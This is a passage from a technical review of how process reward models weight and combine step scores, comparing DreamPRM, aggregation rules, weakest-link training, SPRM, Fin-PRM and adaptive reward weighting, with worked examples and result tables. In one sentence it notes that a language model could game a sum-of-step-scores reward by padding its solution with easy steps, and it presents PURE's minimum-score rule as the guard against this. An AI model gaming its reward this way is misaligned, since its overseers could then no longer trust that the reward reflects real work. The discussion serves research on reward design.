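| Per dataset | 100,000 | 20 | 80.9 | 84.8 |
| Network | 100,000 | 41 | 83.6 | 85.0 |
| Network | 100,000 | 121 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| Network | 100,000 | 201 | 83.1 | 87.5 |
| Table | 10,000 | 10,000 | 83.8 | 88.7 |

Cao and Xie attribute the gap mainly to a difference in distribution between the meta set and the test set. That is hard to accept for these trials, because the two sets are halves of the same benchmark. They should contain very similar questions unless the split happened to separate the subjects.

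Overfitting is a likelier explanation for much of the gap. The outer loss uses the right answers to the meta questions, so when the test questions are the meta set, the weights can adapt to those answers. Across the three networks, increasing the size from 41 to 201 parameters raised accuracy by 2.5 points when the test answers were used to learn the weights, and lowered it by 0.5 points when they weren't. The table can overfit even more easily because it has 10,000 adjustable numbers and a meta set of a few hundred questions.

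The test shows that the weights depend on the meta set, but mostly on its individual questions. It does not show how much accuracy a PRM would lose if the meta set covered the wrong subject. The gain of 3.9 points with only 20 dataset weights is harder to explain by memorised answers, and may mean that even a coarse set of weights is sensitive to the choice of questions.

R-Bench-V, a benchmark that includes physics, counting and games, is further from the meta set. The network raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on it from 27.9% with a single answer to 31.3% with four candidates. Accuracy improved most on physics, from 31.8% to 38.9%, but rose only from 22.6% to 24.6% on counting. Cao and Xie present this as evidence of generalisation, but they give no results for majority voting or an unweighted PRM on this benchmark, so the gain can't be attributed to the weights.

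Developers can avoid the meta set by fixing the weights in advance. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) do this for a generative reward model that judges mathematics, code and safety. They use the same kind of gradient product to explain why training on one domain can harm another. In one experiment, training on mathematics raised mathematics accuracy from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered safety accuracy from 71.9% to 68.9%.

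Their method trains a separate specialist for each domain and then trains one model to imitate all three. In the second stage, each domain gets a preset share of the training loss. Critiques differ in length, which would distort these shares if left uncorrected. If mathematics critiques are three times as long as safety critiques, an equal number of each gives mathematics three quarters of the text and so three quarters of the influence. Su and colleagues scale the loss to restore the intended shares. Using preset shares removes the need for a meta set, but someone has to choose them with no signal from the data about which examples are useful.

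A direct test of learned weights would keep the training data fixed and change only the meta set. Researchers could take VersaPRM's 14 subjects, learn one set of weights from held-out mathematics questions and another from held-out law questions, train a PRM with each, and test both on new questions in each subject. If both PRMs did equally well on law, the weights would mostly reflect the quality of the data. Researchers could also run a stricter test by removing law from both the training data and the meta set, then checking whether learned weights still beat equal ones on law questions. Neither DreamPRM paper reports either experiment.

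## Combining step scores into one verdict

DreamPRM applies its weights during training. A second set of weights applies afterwards, when a developer combines a solution's step scores into the single number that weighted voting or best-of-*N* requires. Most developers use a fixed rule, such as taking the lowest score. Every such rule gives some steps more influence than others, and two rules can rank the same two solutions in opposite orders.

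### How each rule weights the steps

For ranking solutions, the common rules all fit one pattern:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, g(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the score of step *t*, $w_t$ is its weight, and $g$ either leaves the score unchanged or changes its scale. The mean gives every step the weight 1/*T*. The minimum puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the last-step rule puts it all on the final one. Multiplying the scores ranks solutions in the same order as adding their logarithms, so the product has equal weights and $g(p) = \log p$. The sum of log-odds also has equal weights, with $g(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$.

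Suppose solution X has step scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, and solution Y scores 0.70 on all four steps.

| Rule | Steps that decide the result | X | Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | All, equally | 0.74 | 0.70 | X |
| Minimum | The lowest-scoring step | 0.10 | 0.70 | Y |
| Last step | The final step | 0.10 | 0.70 | Y |
| Product | All, but low scores most | 0.09 | 0.24 | Y |
| Sum of log-odds | All, but scores near 0 or 1 most | 6.6 | 3.4 | X |

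The product is most sensitive to low scores because it responds to relative changes. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.11 increases the product by 10%, while raising one from 0.95 to 0.96 increases it by about 1%. Log-odds stretch both ends of the scale. A score of 0.95 adds 2.9 and a score of 0.10 subtracts 2.2, so X's three good steps easily outweigh its bad one. The last-step rule is the only one of the five that depends on the order of the steps. If X's bad step came first, this rule would give X a score of 0.95 and rank it higher.

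Two of the rules also depend on the number of steps. If every step scores 0.95, going from ten steps to thirty lowers the product from 0.60 to 0.21, which favours short solutions, but raises the sum of log-odds from 29 to 88, which favours long ones. The geometric mean, which is the *T*-th root of the product, removes this effect and scores X at 0.54 and Y at 0.70.

Some PRMs output raw scores that can be negative. Multiplying these makes no sense, because two bad steps with negative scores would give a positive product. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that output probabilities and the minimum for those that output raw scores, so differences in results between the two kinds of PRM partly reflect the different rules.

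### Proofs and independent grounds

If X and Y are mathematical proofs, Y is the better choice. A proof fails if any step fails, so if the scores are accurate probabilities, X's chance of being entirely correct can't exceed its lowest score, 0.10. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the exact chance that the proof is correct, which is 0.09 for X and 0.24 for Y.

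The four steps might instead be independent legal grounds for cancelling a contract, such as fraud and duress, where one valid ground is enough. The chance that at least one holds is then 1 − 0.05³ × 0.90, or 99.99%, for X and 1 − 0.30⁴, or 99.2%, for Y. X is slightly better, but the minimum, the last step and the product all rank Y higher.

Most legal arguments combine the two structures, with several grounds that each rest on a short chain of steps. The scores alone don't show which steps depend on which, so no fixed rule can treat both structures correctly.

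Researchers have chosen how to combine step scores partly by judgment. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) chose the geometric mean as a milder alternative to the minimum because a low-scoring step makes an error more likely but doesn't always ruin the chain. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean performed slightly better than the minimum in mathematics but adopted the minimum anyway because one error invalidates a proof, though that reason is much weaker for a history essay.

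### The best rule depends on the labels

The right rule also depends on what the PRM learned to predict. Zhang and colleagues point out that the minimum and the product make sense when each score is the chance that a step is correct. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step on.

Suppose such a PRM scores the four steps of a solution to a hard problem 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.98. The early scores are low because much of the work remains, not because those steps are wrong. The minimum is 0.3 and the product is 0.12, even though the PRM's last score rates the solution as almost certainly right. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked much better than using the minimum or the product for several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for PRMs trained on labels from people or language models. *Easy-to-Hard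 Generalization* (2024) had already reported the same contrast between PRMs trained on PRM800K and on *Math-Shepherd* data.

The form of the Monte Carlo labels matters too. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared ten rules on mathematics and programming problems, using soft labels, which record the share of successful continuations. The minimum and the product did worse than an ORM, while the maximum, which scores a solution by its best step, did better. Scoring a proof by its best step can make sense with these labels because the highest score often comes late in the solution, when the PRM has processed most of the work.

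In another test on GSM8K with three base models, the maximum beat the minimum by 2.3 to 3.5 points with soft labels but lost to it by 1.1 to 2.2 points with hard labels. This is probably because a hard label of 0 means no continuation recovered from the step, so a low score suggests a fatal mistake, not just a hard problem.

The maximum is a poor choice elsewhere. *VisualPRM* (2025) tested three kinds of PRM on questions with images. The mean was best for all three, beating the minimum by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The maximum scored 3.3 and 4.5 points below the minimum for two of them and matched it for the third.

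Noise in the scores also affects which way of combining them works best. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) describes a model that scores each step for validity and for redundancy. For validity, taking the minimum clearly beat both kinds of mean. For redundancy, where the model was less accurate, averaging did slightly better than taking the most extreme score, perhaps because it evens out errors. But averaging also weakens the signal from a real mistake. If one step's score drops from 0.95 to 0.10, the mean falls by 0.21 in a four-step solution but by only 0.04 in a twenty-step one.

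### Results across 14 subjects

Zeng and colleagues compared the minimum, the mean and the last of VersaPRM's step scores on their MMLU-Pro questions. The minimum gave the largest gains overall, under both weighted voting and best-of-*N*. This fits the label-based explanation, because VersaPRM's labels mark whether each step is acceptable.

The minimum step score was also used for the mathematics PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, whose Monte Carlo labels might suit another rule better. That choice could explain some of Math-Shepherd's weakness outside mathematics, but probably not much. Math-Shepherd was trained on hard labels, and the minimum worked well with hard labels on GSM8K. The Qwen PRM, which was trained on human labels, also had similarly small gains.

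Lee and colleagues tested four rules with their discriminative PRM on the same subjects. These are the best-of-16 results in percent correct:

| Solutions written by | Majority voting | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 64.2 |
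| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0 | 72.6 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 71.9 |

Lee and colleagues call the differences marginal. That is fair for the minimum and the product, but less so for the mean, which trails the minimum with every generator, by up to 2.5 points, or about 52 questions. With the 70-billion-parameter generator, the PRM barely beats majority voting, and only under some of the rules.

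These results combine all 14 subjects, so they don't show whether the mean works better in law, where arguments may rest on several grounds, than in mathematics. The multiple-choice format may also hide such a difference, because each solution must end in one option and often reaches it through a single chain of steps.

Other tests also found small differences between the rules. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last step's score with the product of the step scores in best-of-8 selection. For three small generators, the averages differed by one point or less. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules on questions with images. The geometric mean was best or close to best, but most of the others gave similar gains.

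### Mixing step scores with an answer score

A developer can also score the final answer separately and decide how much it should count. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, tested this on questions with images. Their PRM scores each reasoning step and then the answer, and the combined score is

$$S = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t + (1 - \lambda)\, a$$

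where $a$ is the answer's score and $\lambda$ is the share given to the steps. The researchers sampled 16 solutions to each question in the M3CoT dataset and raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 100%. Accuracy first rose and then fell, so a mixture beat either score alone. Their default is 20% for the steps. In a solution with four steps, each step then counts for 5% and the answer for 80%, which is close to the last-step rule.

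The PRM's accuracy suggests why both parts help. An 8-billion-parameter version judged 90.5% of answers correctly on questions from its training set but only 84.7% on new questions. Its accuracy on steps fell much less, from 85.1% to 83.7%. Its step judgments seem to carry over to new questions better than its answer judgments, although this comparison doesn't test new subjects.

Chen and colleagues then used the scores to choose good and bad solutions for training a language model. Choosing by the mixed score gave 71.7% on M3CoT, compared with 69.7% for the PRM's answer score alone and 70.0% for the true answers. The mixed score was also best on two other benchmarks, beating the true answers by 0.8 and 1.2 points. The best value of $\lambda$ may not carry over to other material, because the researchers tested different values only on M3CoT, which also supplied training data for the generator.

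### Giving later steps more weight

*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights steps by their position and uses the result as a reward for training a language model on questions with free-form answers. It needs no separate PRM because the step scores come from the language model's own probabilities.

The model first sees the question with its correct answer and writes several reference solutions. The method keeps the one that makes the correct answer most probable. The model then answers without help, and the method cuts its reasoning into *m* pieces of equal length. Each piece before the last gets the score

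$$r_i = \max_t \left[ \log \pi(s_t \mid q, z_{1:i}) - \log \pi(s_t \mid q, \text{masked}) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, $q$ is the question, $z_{1:i}$ is the reasoning up to piece *i*, and $s_t$ is the reference solution from its step *t* onwards. The score is high if some remaining part of the reference solution is much more probable given the reasoning so far than given a masked version of that reasoning. The last piece's score is the log-probability of the correct answer.

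The reward for the whole solution is a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i r_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-i}}$$

The stated purpose is to allow a "grace period" in which the model can explore or correct an early mistake. But the paper's algorithm puts the raw step number into the sigmoid, so the weights are 0.73, 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 and then almost 1. In a ten-step solution, the first step gets 7.7% of the total weight and the last gets 10.5%, compared with 10% each in a plain average. In the earlier example, these weights give X a score of 0.71 and Y a score of 0.70, so X ranks higher, as it does with the mean. Centring the sigmoid on the fifth step would discount early steps much more, giving the first a weight of 0.02.

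The researchers trained and tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DROP, a set of reading questions that often need arithmetic, and separately on medical exam questions. They averaged the verdicts of three language-model judges to measure accuracy. P2S reached 70.7% on DROP, compared with 68.4% for the best other method, and 24.3% on the medical questions, compared with 22.9%. However, one of the three judges rated P2S below the untrained model on the medical questions.

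Replacing the sigmoid weights with a plain average lowered the DROP result by 2.7 points to 68.0%, slightly below the 68.4% reached with no step scores. The decrease is surprisingly large for such a small change in the weights, especially as the step scores are used only when all four sampled answers to a question are wrong. Zhong and colleagues used one random seed, so variation between training runs could explain much of the difference. Both tests also use the same kind of questions as the training data, so they don't measure performance on subjects the model hasn't seen.

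### What a rule can do with bad scores

A combination rule can only use the information in the step scores. If right and wrong solutions to history questions get the same mix of scores, they also get the same mix of minimums, means and products, so no rule can separate them. The product is a partial exception because it also depends on the number of steps. If shorter solutions to a question are more often right, the product will tend to choose better ones even when the scores are meaningless, but a developer could count the steps without a PRM.

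The choice of combining rule can help when step scores are too high but still in the right order. If a PRM gives wrong steps 0.90 and right steps 0.97, the minimum still separates a faulty solution from a sound one. With one wrong step in twenty, the mean separates them by only 0.0035, which a little noise would hide.

VersaPRM scored every step at 0.98 or higher in the solution that wrongly chose biotin as the vitamin needed for beta-oxidation, so no rule for combining the scores would reject it. With ContextPRM's scores, the verdict depends on the rule. The minimum and the product are both about 0.01 or less, but the mean is 0.59. The sum of log-odds is above 14, which corresponds to near-certain approval, because two scores of almost exactly 1 outweigh the low ones.

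The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of verifier in the 14-subject test. Switching from the worst rule to the best gained between 0.8 and 2.5 points, while the generative ORM beat the PRM with its best rule by 2.0 to 5.1 points. Still, changing the rule requires no retraining. Wang and colleagues found that rules that worked well on their training data also tended to work well on test problems, so a developer with some marked solutions in law could compare the rules on those first.

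## Learning which steps and which reward signals should count more

Rules such as the minimum and the mean fix in advance how much each step counts. Learning these weights from data requires credit assignment, or deciding how much each step contributed to the final result. This is difficult because checking a ten-step solution against an answer key can show that it failed, but not which step caused the failure.

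Giving every step the same credit penalizes good steps along with bad ones, and a step's Monte Carlo label depends on what comes after it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* argues that credit should depend on whether the step itself is correct, and describes how to learn this credit from final answers alone.

### Finding the weakest step from final answers

The method assumes that a solution is correct only if every step is. It uses multiple instance learning, a technique for data in which groups have labels but their members don't. For example, a pathologist might mark a whole tissue slide as cancerous without outlining the tumour, so the model must learn which region contains it. Here the group is a solution, and its members are the partial solutions that end at step 1, step 2 and so on. The PRM outputs a probability $p_t$ that the first *t* steps contain an error, so higher scores are worse,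 the reverse of the usual scale.

The simplest version takes the highest error probability as the score for the whole solution. When the researchers tried this, the PRM turned into an ORM. The last partial solution is the complete solution, so the PRM could fit every label by judging only that one and giving the earlier ones uninformative scores.

They replaced the maximum with a weighted sum:

$$\hat{p} = w_1 p_1 + \dots + w_T p_T, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\exp(p_1/\alpha) + \dots + \exp(p_T/\alpha)}$$

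Training pushes $\hat{p}$ towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and towards 0 if it is right. The temperature $\alpha$ controls how much the weights favour the partial solutions most likely to contain an error. If three partial solutions have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the third gets 99.9% of the weight and $\hat{p}$ is 0.90. With $\alpha$ = 1, it gets 51% and $\hat{p}$ is 0.54.

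The paper proves that, under a mild assumption about the data, a small enough $\alpha$ makes the true error labels the best possible fit. But the main experiments use $\alpha$ = 1, where the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest, so the rule is closer to averaging the error scores than to taking the highest one. If the first error in a ten-step solution is at step 6, a perfect PRM would output 0 for the first five steps and 1 for the last five. That gives $\hat{p}$ = 0.73, and training would still push up the error scores of the five correct partial solutions. The researchers describe this trade-off. As they raised $\alpha$, the PRM did better on olympiad problems and worse on GSM8K.

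They trained on solutions from the *Math-Shepherd* dataset and discarded its step labels. These are the average F1 scores on *ProcessBench* for PRMs built on two base models:

| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo step labels | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| Best competing method | 30.9 | 38.1 |
| Weakest link | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The researchers chose $\alpha$ based on the Qwen model's results on the MATH part of *ProcessBench*. Without that part, the lead over the best competitor falls from 2.1 points to about 1 for the Qwen model but stays at about 6 for the Llama model. When used to select solutions to MATH-500 problems, the PRM averaged 55.2% accuracy over three generators and three values of *N*, compared with 54.2% for the next-best PRM and 50.2% for majority voting.

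Another experiment shows how much the outcome label matters. The researchers labeled each PRM800K solution by whether it contained any wrong step, and hid the step labels. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, the resulting PRM performed nearly as well as one trained on all the step labels. An answer key provides a weaker label, especially on a multiple-choice law exam, where a faulty argument can easily lead to the right option. All the experiments used mathematics, so they don't show how well the method works in other subjects.

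An earlier method, PURE, applied the weakest-link idea to reinforcement learning, in which a language model generates solutions to problems and training makes high-reward solutions more likely. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the model can raise it by adding easy steps that the PRM scores well. PURE uses the lowest step score instead, so adding easy steps doesn't increase the reward. However, PURE needs a PRM that already works, and its experiments were also in mathematics.

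### Sharing the credit among steps

A correct step can be decisive or useless, and the weakest-link method does not distinguish between the two. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, approach this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. Each person receives their average contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed. Applied to the steps of a solution, the credit of step *t* is

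$$\phi_t = \frac{1}{T!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(\text{Pre}_\pi(t) \cup \{t\}) - v(\text{Pre}_\pi(t)) \right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders of the *T* steps, $\text{Pre}_\pi(t)$ is the set of steps before *t* in that order, and $v$ is the value of a set of steps.

As an illustration, take a question about whether a buyer can enforce an oral agreement to buy land. Step 1 says that such contracts must be in writing, step 2 says that this one was oral, and step 3 repeats the question. Let the value of a set be the amount by which it raises the chance of a right answer: 0.2 for step 1 alone, 0.1 for step 2 alone and 0.6 for both. Step 3 never adds anything. Each row shows what the steps contribute when they arrive in that order:

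| Order of arrival | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the written order, step 2 gets twice as much credit as step 1 because it completes the argument. The average removes this advantage and gives the legal rule more credit than the fact.

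Most real solutions make no sense with their steps rearranged. Bao and colleagues prove that if only the written order is allowed, the Shapley value reduces to the first row of the table, the rise in value from one partial solution to the next. Small estimation errors can change the sign of these differences. If the true values before and after a step are 0.60 and 0.62, an error of 0.03 in one of them can make a helpful step look harmful.

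SPRM uses a continuous version of the Shapley value instead. A language model or embedding model turns the question and each step into a vector. A small network $V$ then learns to predict from all the vectors together whether the final answer is right. The credit of step *t* is

$$\delta_t = (x_t - b) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_t}\big(B + a(X - B)\big)\, da$$

$x_t$ is the step's vector, $b$ is a vector for empty text, $X$ is the full list of vectors, and $B$ is a list of the same length with $b$ in every place. The calculation starts with every vector at $b$, gradually moves them all to their real values, and adds up how much the change in step *t* moves the prediction. The credits of the question and the steps add up to the total change in the prediction. These credits describe how the small network makes its prediction, which may not match what would happen if a writer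 left the step out.

SPRM uses two further signals to reduce the noise. For the first, it blanks out one step's vector and measures the change in the prediction, allowing for interactions with the steps just before it. If this change and the step's credit have opposite signs, SPRM drops the step's label. The second signal comes from similar steps in other solutions. If those solutions succeed more often than average, the step gets a positive label. The PRM learns to predict both kinds of label, and its score is the average of the two predictions.

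Bao and colleagues trained SPRM from Qwen3-4B on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions without their step labels. Its F1 on *ProcessBench* depended heavily on how they built the labels:

| Source of step labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Rise in value from one partial solution to the next | 35.5 |
| Integrated credit, with no share for the question | 36.1 |
| Integrated credit | 50.2 |
| Integrated credit with the sign check | 55.4 |
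| Similar steps only | 33.4 |
| Integrated credit, sign check and similar steps | 60.0 |

The full version scored well above the 35.5 of a PRM with the same base model that learned to give every step the label of the final answer. It also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which was trained on human labels and scored 55.0. But the comparison leaves out Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which averages 73.5 on the same benchmark.

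The last gain in the table, from an F1 of 55.4 to 60.0, may be somewhat fragile. The 60.0 was measured with equal weight on the two predictions. Giving the integrated credit 75% of the weight lowered F1 to 54.7, and giving it 25% lowered F1 to 43.8. A developer working on another subject would probably have to tune the weights again.

SPRM also discards the size of each Shapley credit before training the PRM, converting positive credits to 1 and all others to 0. In the land example, steps 1 and 2 would both get a label of 1, whatever their shares. The PRM therefore learns to separate helpful steps from unhelpful ones, but not to give a decisive step more weight than a slightly useful one.

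To test their method on code, Bao and colleagues trained a new PRM on 4,697 programs. With 32 candidates per problem, it solved 52.1% of 134 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 48.6% for a PRM trained with the final result as the label for every step, a difference of about five problems. This suggests that the labeling method works for code. The paper calls this cross-domain transfer, but the experiment does not show whether a PRM trained on mathematics can judge code. The method also needs a reliable check of the final result.

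### Steps that make the right answer more likely

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the importance of a step without any reward model. Their aim is to shorten the reasoning of a language model during reinforcement learning without cutting the parts it needs. They divide the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step, they calculate how probable the language model finds the correct answer:

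$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|a^*|} \log p(a^* \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

Here $a^*$ is the correct answer, $|a^*|$ is its length in tokens, and $x$ is the question. A step earns a reward only if it lifts this figure above its previous maximum:

$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

A solution also receives a penalty if it is longer than the median correct solution to the same problem. For a length $L$ and a target $L_{\text{target}}$, the total penalty is $P = \lambda (L - L_{\text{target}})/L_{\text{target}}$, where $\lambda$ is 1 in the experiments. The steps share it unequally:

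$$r_k = \Delta_k - P\, w_k, \qquad w_k \propto e^{-(\ell_k - \ell_{k-1})/\tau}$$

The weights add up to 1, and a step that raised the probability a lot pays little of the penalty.

Suppose a one-token answer starts with a probability of 0.1, which rises to 0.2 after the first step and 0.8 after the second, and doesn't change after the third. The logarithm of the probability rises by 0.69, 1.39 and 0. If the solution is 50% too long and $\tau$ is 1, the penalty is divided among the steps as 0.14, 0.07 and 0.29. Subtracting these amounts gives final rewards of 0.55, 1.31 and −0.29, so training discourages the third step.

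A deletion test supports this measure of importance. Li and colleagues took 570 correct solutions to math problems, removed one late step from each, and had the language model continue from there. Removing a high-gain step lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-gain step. They compared steps of similar length and position, so those factors can't easily explain the difference.

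Training on 40,000 mathematics problems cut the average length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers by 56.3% over six benchmarks and raised average accuracy from 42.3% to 46.5%. The unequal weights account for some of the shortening but almost none of the accuracy gain. A version that divided the penalty equally among the steps reached 46.3% accuracy, with answers about a quarter longer than those from the unequally weighted version.

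Two of the six benchmarks lie outside the training subject: the science questions of GPQA and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. These are the accuracies before and after training, in percent:

| Language model | GPQA, before | GPQA, after | LiveCodeBench, before | LiveCodeBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.2 | 36.9 | 17.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.0 | 49.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 |
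| Qwen3-14B | 63.9 | 64.0 | not tested | not tested |

The gains in accuracy shrink as the models grow, and one turns into a small loss. The shortening carries over better. Compared with equal penalties, the unequal ones made the 1.5B model's answers 22% shorter in science and 11% shorter in code. This is a test outside the training domain, but it measures how a language model behaves after training. Computing the weights requires the correct answer, so they can't be used to score a new solution when the answer is unknown.

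### Where the three measures disagree

All three methods learn from final answers, but they treat the same step differently:

| Type of step | Weakest link | SPRM | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error in a solution with a wrong answer | High error score | Negative credit | No step reward or penalty |
| Correct step that settles the question | Same target as any correct step | Large credit, but a label of 1 like any helpful step | Large reward, small share of penalty |
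| Correct step that repeats an earlier one | Same target as any correct step | Credit near 0, so the label is unreliable | No reward, large share of penalty |
| False step that leads to the right answer | Low error score | Probably positive credit | Reward |

The table shows the goals of training, not how well each method achieves them. The probability-gain method has no effect in the first row because Li and colleagues apply step rewards only to solutions with a correct answer. Their method can teach a language model which correct reasoning to keep, but not where wrong reasoning failed.

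The last row matters most for law. In Lee and colleagues' "Good Samaritan" example, a false sentence about the law supports the right conclusion, so a language model would probably assign the right answer a higher probability after reading it. SPRM's small network would not learn to penalise the sentence unless similar ones often appeared in failed solutions. The weakest-link method would count the whole solution as free of errors. None of the three methods can learn from that question's answer key that the sentence is false.

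### Combining several scores for one step

One way to catch such a sentence is to score each step in several ways, including a check of its facts. The developer then has to decide how much each score counts. *Fin-PRM* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to finance. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from CFLUE, a Chinese benchmark with experts' explanations of the answers. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the solutions, and the researchers kept 3,000 of them.

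Each step gets three scores between 0 and 1:

- Importance is the share of eight continuations from the step that reach the right answer, as in Monte Carlo labelling.
- Quality is a language model's rating of the step's logic and relevance.
- Accuracy is the average of two yes-or-no verdicts by the same language model. One concerns the procedure, and the other compares the step's facts with the expert's explanation and a list of financial terms.

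The combined score weights each one by a softmax of the scores themselves:

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

The step's label is 1 if the combined score is above 0.5. The weighting favours the highest score, although Zhu and colleagues say it emphasises the most informative one. If a step scores 1 for importance and 0 for quality and accuracy, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the combined score is 0.58 and the step counts as correct. With a plain average, the score would be 0.33 and the step would count as incorrect. Such a mix of scores is realistic, because a strong language model can often recover from a false statement.

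The weakest-link method uses almost the same formula with the opposite effect. Its scores are probabilities of error, so the softmax gives more weight to scores that indicate a likely error. Reversing the sign in Fin-PRM's exponents would have the same effect, and the step in the example would then score 0.16.

Fin-PRM also learns a label for the whole solution, and this label has a similar weakness. A solution scores 1 for a right answer, plus 1.5 times the share of relevant financial concepts it mentions, and its label is positive if the total is above 1.25. A solution with a wrong answer can therefore get a positive label if it mentions more than 83% of the concepts.

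Despite these weaknesses, Fin-PRM worked well on finance questions. When choosing among 16 solutions to each CFLUE question, it beat majority voting by more than 5 points, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did worse than majority voting. The 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM was nearly as useful as Fin-PRM for selecting training data. A language model trained on 1,000 solutions selected by Fin-PRM reached 58.2% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the mathematics PRM's selection and 43.8% for a random selection.

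Zhu and colleagues also tested Fin-PRM outside finance, on MATH-500. It beat majority voting with up to eight solutions, roughly matched it with 16, and performed about as well as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B throughout. The result is encouraging because the PRM was trained on only 3,000 finance solutions. But finance questions often involve calculation, and the base model, Qwen3-8B, was already good at mathematics.

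None of these results shows that the softmax itself helped. The paper's ablation study varies a different weight, the balance between the average step score and the score for the whole solution. Weighting the two equally worked best, and using the step scores alone was consistently worse. The softmax weights change from step to step, but they are calculated from the scores by a fixed formula rather than learned.

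### Giving more weight to what the model does badly

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights during training. They trained language models to choose chess moves and explain them. Chess suits this work because Stockfish, a strong chess program, can check many of the claims in an explanation.

The language model first learned from 10,000 sample explanations, written in a fixed format so that a simple program could find each claim. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good moves and true claims. Six of the seven signals for the claims covered the estimated chance of winning, the positional advantage (measured in pawns), the expected continuation, captures, checks and forced mates. The seventh tested whether the chosen move was the one the explanation rated highest.

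For each signal *k*, the method keeps a running average $\mu_k$ of the language model's recent rewards. The remaining room for improvement is $h_k = 1 - \mu_k$, and the weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{h_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{h_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. If a weight falls below 0.05, the method raises it to that floor and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With three signals at averages of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47. This is the reverse of Fin-PRM's softmax, since the lowest-scoring signal now counts most.

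All seven weights started at about 0.14. The language model soon learned to recognise checks, and the weight for that signal fell to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 training steps. The weight for predicting the continuation rose to 0.24 by step 300. The paper lists a temperature of 1.0, but with seven signals, no weight can fall below about 0.058 at that setting. The drop to 0.05 implies a lower temperature, perhaps from a variant in the paper that lowers it when performance is uneven.

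The adaptive weights helped most when the language model had first been trained on many chess positions. After initial training on a million positions, the average error in the estimated chance of winning was 18.7 percentage points with adaptive weights and 22.0 with fixed ones, and the overlap with Stockfish's continuation was 0.40 versus 0.38. After initial training on only 10,000 positions, the gains were modest.

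Rewarding the claims at all made a much larger difference. With Qwen3-8B, rewarding only the move gave 53.4% accuracy, and 72.1% of the explanations agreed with the chosen move. Adding the seven signals left accuracy almost unchanged at 53.6% but raised agreement to 97.8%. The same kind of training on a Llama model raised agreement from 31.2% to 98.5%.

Weighting reward signals by their room for improvement is risky when a signal is noisy or too hard to learn. The training reward for predicting the continuation stayed below 0.05, yet this signal had the largest weight. A signal with random labels would behave the same way, because the language model could never learn to predict them. Chess labels are fairly reliable because they come from a strong program, but in law, a weight that rises with failure could give the most weight to the signal with the worst labels. DreamPRM's dataset weights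 avoid this particular problem because they depend on whether a dataset helps on held-out questions.

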